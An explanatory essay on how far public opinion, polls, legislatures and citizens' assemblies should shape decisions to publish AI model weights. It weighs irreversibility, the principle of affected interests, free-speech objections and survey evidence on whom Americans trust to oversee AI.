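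## How much public views should count in a release decision

NTIA invited comments on model weights and then decided for itself what to recommend. Some politicians think the public is owed more than that. Senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington forum in 2026 that "the public has had virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Applied to model weights, the case for giving the public a say has three premises and a conclusion:

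1. Publishing a model's weights creates risks and benefits for people who did not choose them.
2. Nobody can undo the publication.
3. People affected by such a choice should share in making it.
4. Therefore a release needs public input or public authorisation.

Asking for public input leaves the decision with the developer, like consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Requiring authorisation gives someone outside the company the power to refuse a release, so it needs a much stronger argument.

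### Risks that other people bear

The first premise is clearly true. A caller with a cloned voice can steal the savings of someone who never downloaded the model that produced the voice. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) adds that this kind of fraud may harm some groups more than others.

But keeping weights private also has effects that people did not choose, such as less privacy for a clinic's patients and more power for the company that holds the weights. If such effects justify public input, they justify it for decisions to withhold weights too.

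The second premise is meant to break this symmetry, since only the decision to publish is irreversible. That is a good reason to wait if the developer will learn something in the meantime. As a rough rule, waiting is worthwhile when

q × p × H > m × B

where p is the probability that the model would do serious harm if published, H is the size of that harm, q is the chance that tests would reveal the danger during the wait, m is the number of months and B is the benefit that users lose each month. Suppose that p is 2 per cent, H is £5 billion and q is one half. Testing then prevents £50 million of harm on average. If users lose £10 million a month, a four-month wait is worth it and a six-month wait is not.

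Irreversibility matters here because it makes the potential harm from a release large. If a company could recall its model, it would do so at the first sign of trouble, and the harm would stop. Irreversibility therefore supports a delay for testing, but it does not justify keeping weights private indefinitely.

As with NTIA's thresholds, specialists can estimate p and q, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a fraud victim's loss against a clinic's savings. The public's claim to be heard is strongest on that question.

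### Whether being affected earns a share in the decision

Political theorists call the third premise the principle of affected interests. It is too broad as it stands, because companies could sell very little if everyone affected by a product could vote on it. A new supermarket may ruin the grocer across the road, who has no vote on whether it opens. Car makers don't ask pedestrians before selling heavy vehicles that endanger them.

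A defender of the principle can reply that the public already has a say in these cases through the law. Legislators decide how safe a car must be, and regulators test medicines before companies may sell them. The grocer's loss also differs from a pedestrian's injury because it comes from customers' freedom to shop elsewhere. This suggests a narrower principle, that people should have a say, at least through representatives, in the rules for activities that could seriously harm them without their consent. The narrower principle is easier to defend, but it supports public control over general rules rather than a public vote on each release. It would also not apply to most models, such as one that only summarises letters, because they could hardly do serious harm.

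Another weakness of voting is that it ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose a country has 50 million adults. One million of them would use a newly released model and gain £100 each, while the other 49 million would each bear an extra risk of fraud equivalent to losing £1. The release would bring £100 million in benefits and £49 million in costs, but if people voted only in their own interests, it would lose by 49 to one. If the risk were equivalent to losing £3 each, the costs would be £147 million and the same vote would give the better result. Discussion can help, because people may come to accept a small risk for the sake of others, or propose that the users pay for protection against fraud.

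A harder problem is that publicly released weights may affect people anywhere in the world, since anyone can download them. Polls and laws are national, and most polls on this subject are American. A principle based on who is affected gives no reason to count only Americans.

Americans disagree about sharing authority with other countries. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 51 per cent of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 per cent when cooperation would require the country to cede control.

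Seger and colleagues suggest drawing a mini-public from the whole world's population, and note that Meta has run a nearly global process of this kind. Until such a body has any authority over release, a national public can claim a say in decisions by companies subject to its country's laws. People in other countries would be no better off if the company decided alone. But a government could not fairly say that everyone affected had consented.

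### Refusals that do not stop a release

Even if a country's public had full authority over releases, it could not stop a developer abroad from publishing a similar model. Restrictions on access also sometimes fail quickly, as Meta's did with the first Llama. Seger and colleagues describe another case, in which Google researchers published a technique for imitating styles in generated images but withheld the code because of possible misuse. Within eleven days someone had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, and they then published the result. Reproducing a published technique is much easier than training a leading language model, so a refusal to release such a model would probably take longer to fail.

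The objection weakens the case for refusing a release more than it weakens the case for involving the public. When an equally capable model is already available, publishing another adds little risk, but withholding or delaying it also deprives users of little, because they can download the first one. Developers' own refusals are no more effective against rivals abroad than the public's would be, yet few people conclude that developers should not be allowed to refuse.

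Another objection is that publishing weights may be a form of expression. Nobody needs a majority's permission to publish a book, and if weights deserve the same protection, the right to free speech should prevent a public vote on their release. The Center for Democracy & Technology and others made a legal version of this argument to NTIA. One reply is that weights are also working parts of a machine, and a government may regulate what a machine does. But some courts have protected software as speech even though it is also a working part of a machine, so this reply does not settle the matter.

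Still, a right to publish limits only what a government may forbid. A developer can ask the public for its view, or even promise to follow it, without giving up anyone's rights. Seger and colleagues also count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes, so a legislature does not become less democratic by respecting free speech. Voters seem to take the free speech objection seriously without finding it decisive. The Fulcrum reports that in a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, majorities found the argument that prohibitions violate freedom of expression convincing, but large majorities favoured strong agencies to regulate AI. Those voters were judging rules on matters such as deepfakes and biased decisions, and might weigh free speech differently for model weights.

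### Access and control

Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily give the public a say in decisions about AI, even though some developers describe open release as a way of "democratising" it. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it. The first three widen access to AI or its proceeds, while the fourth is about control.

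Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Publishing the model reduced Stability AI's control over its use, but the company that decided to publish it was also unelected. Seger and colleagues observe that Mostaque did not address who should make such a high-stakes decision.

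A public that did have control might choose to restrict access. For example, chemists could easily use an AI drug-discovery tool to find new toxins. Pharmaceutical researchers would benefit greatly from the tool, but hardly anyone else would have a use for it. A citizens' assembly might therefore allow only licensed laboratories to run it, on condition that any medicines they discover are available to everyone who needs them. Few people would have access to the model, but the public would share its benefits and control over it. Democracies already restrict some medicines and regulate hazardous laboratories, and governments restrict nuclear weapons by treaty.

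The same assembly might want to publish the weights of a translation model. Seger and colleagues argue that public control should come before wider access, because the value of access depends on the interests and values of the people it affects. They do not argue that the public would usually prefer restriction. Someone who thinks access to knowledge is a right would reject putting control first, at least for models that pose little danger. The paper is more persuasive on its narrower point that a company cannot claim public consent just because its product is free to download.

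### Whether people want a say, and whom they trust

The case for counting public views is stronger if people want a say in AI, and one poll suggests that they do. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The poll of 1,502 registered voters, held in September 2026, was commissioned for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had just lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him.

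The result is plausible, but billionaires are an unpopular alternative, and a comparison with independent scientists or a federal agency would be more useful. People who want "the public" to decide may also be thinking of elections, a referendum or more attention from politicians. AI came last when the same voters rated how much they cared about 13 issues, and many who want a say may therefore not want to spend several weekends exercising it.

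RAND, a research organisation, asked more carefully about institutions. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered six or higher, including 48 per cent who answered ten.

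Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships, even though 72 per cent of the full sample had rated American leadership in AI at six or higher out of ten. People more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

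Sargent and colleagues take "none of the above" to mean that people had no opinion or preferred not to answer. But some of them may have had a firm opinion, namely that they trusted nobody on the list. The list did not include a legislature, a panel of scientists or a mini-public.

The question was also about who should run AI, which is not quite the same as who should regulate it. The difference matters for open weights because they have no single operator. The option closest to open weights was "no oversight necessary", and people who cared more about monitoring were less likely to choose it. Each extra point on the ten-point monitoring scale multiplied the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 0.73, and the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23. This suggests some discomfort with letting anyone operate the most capable systems, but respondents did not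 consider model weights specifically.

Other polls give different rankings. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61 per cent technology companies, 51 per cent federal agencies and 37 per cent elected officials. People could evidently trust more than one body, since the figures add up to 220 per cent. The high figure for companies is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's finding that people distrust the companies' leaders, although they may trust a firm's expertise more than its executives. The high figure for experts fits the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which scientific organisations came first. Neither result means that people want experts to settle questions of value for them.

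### Public views as information for experts

The least demanding role for public views is to inform a decision that experts still make. For example, the developer imagined earlier, whose model is good at finding security holes, could ask a mini-public how much added hacking risk it would accept in return for cheaper and more private software tools. It would do this several months before publishing the model's weights. Specialists would estimate the actual risk. The developer would then publish both answers with its decision and explain any departure from the mini-public's recommendation.

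This could be done in time for a real release if the developer started early, and it would improve on developers' exercises so far, which mostly concerned chatbots' behaviour. It would satisfy the demand for input but not for authorisation, because a company could ignore an unwelcome answer, or commission several surveys and publicise the most convenient one. Facts and values are also harder to separate than this arrangement assumes, because specialists have to decide which harms are serious enough to measure before they can estimate them.

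### Public views as a limit set by law

Elected legislators could instead set a limit that binds every developer in the country. A law might forbid publishing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability until an independent body had tested them. For the imagined release, the legislature would have to define that level, pay for the testers and give them power to act before publication. The law would also need a deadline for testing, so that the testers could not block a model by doing nothing, and a rule for altered copies of models that are already public. Courts could strike down the law if it violated free speech, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it.

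Majority support in polls does not guarantee a law. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, compares AI with guns. Most Americans have wanted stricter gun laws for decades and close to 90 per cent support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. On AI, 65 per cent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.

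Money and low public attention both make legislation harder. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which passed with the help of 55 organisations. His article *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* describes the act as requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse. That is still far short of deciding whose weights may be published. When Bores ran for Congress, a group whose funders included OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him, while another group, with $20 million from Anthropic, spent money in his favour. He lost the race, in which outside spending exceeded $40 million.

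Both sides spent heavily, so the defeat does not prove that industry money decided the race. Bores had predicted that losing would scare other politicians away from the subject, but he told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates and 16 members of Congress contacted him afterwards. Voters' priorities may be the larger obstacle, because legislators risk little by ignoring an issue that ranks last of 13. The Los Angeles Times also reports that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, so voters cannot easily express a view about AI by choosing between the parties.

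### A mini-public with the power to decide

In the most demanding arrangement, a mini-public decides whether the developer may publish the weights. The panel would need a law or a binding agreement with the developer to give it that power. Its members would need training in advance, more than two options to choose from, and access to confidential test results, including details that could help an attacker.

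Seger and colleagues argue that a group chosen by lot has a stronger claim to legitimacy than self-selected participants, and that companies can delegate difficult decisions to such a group. One of the five authors worked at the Collective Intelligence Project and so had an interest in such exercises, but the point about self-selection is sound, as the comments to NTIA illustrate. It is less certain that this legitimacy extends to binding decisions. Voters did not choose the members and cannot remove them, and a person harmed by the released model could reasonably question whether 100 strangers had the right to accept the risk.

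A randomly chosen panel can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 per cent of the public would oppose the release after hearing the evidence, roughly one in seven panels of 100 would still have a majority in favour. Requiring a two-thirds vote to publish would almost eliminate that error. But if 55 per cent of the informed public supported release, the same rule would block it about 99 times in 100. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides much of the outcome by choosing what happens when the panel is divided. Release cannot be undone, which is a reason to favour delay in such cases, but the harm to users from waiting is a reason to limit how long the delay lasts.

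A legislature could require by law that the most capable models be tested, ask a citizens' assembly to recommend how much risk is acceptable, and leave specialists to check each model against that limit. The assembly would not have to judge every model, and it would finish its work before any particular release, so developers would not have to wait months for it to meet. It would need to meet again when models gained abilities that its members had not considered.
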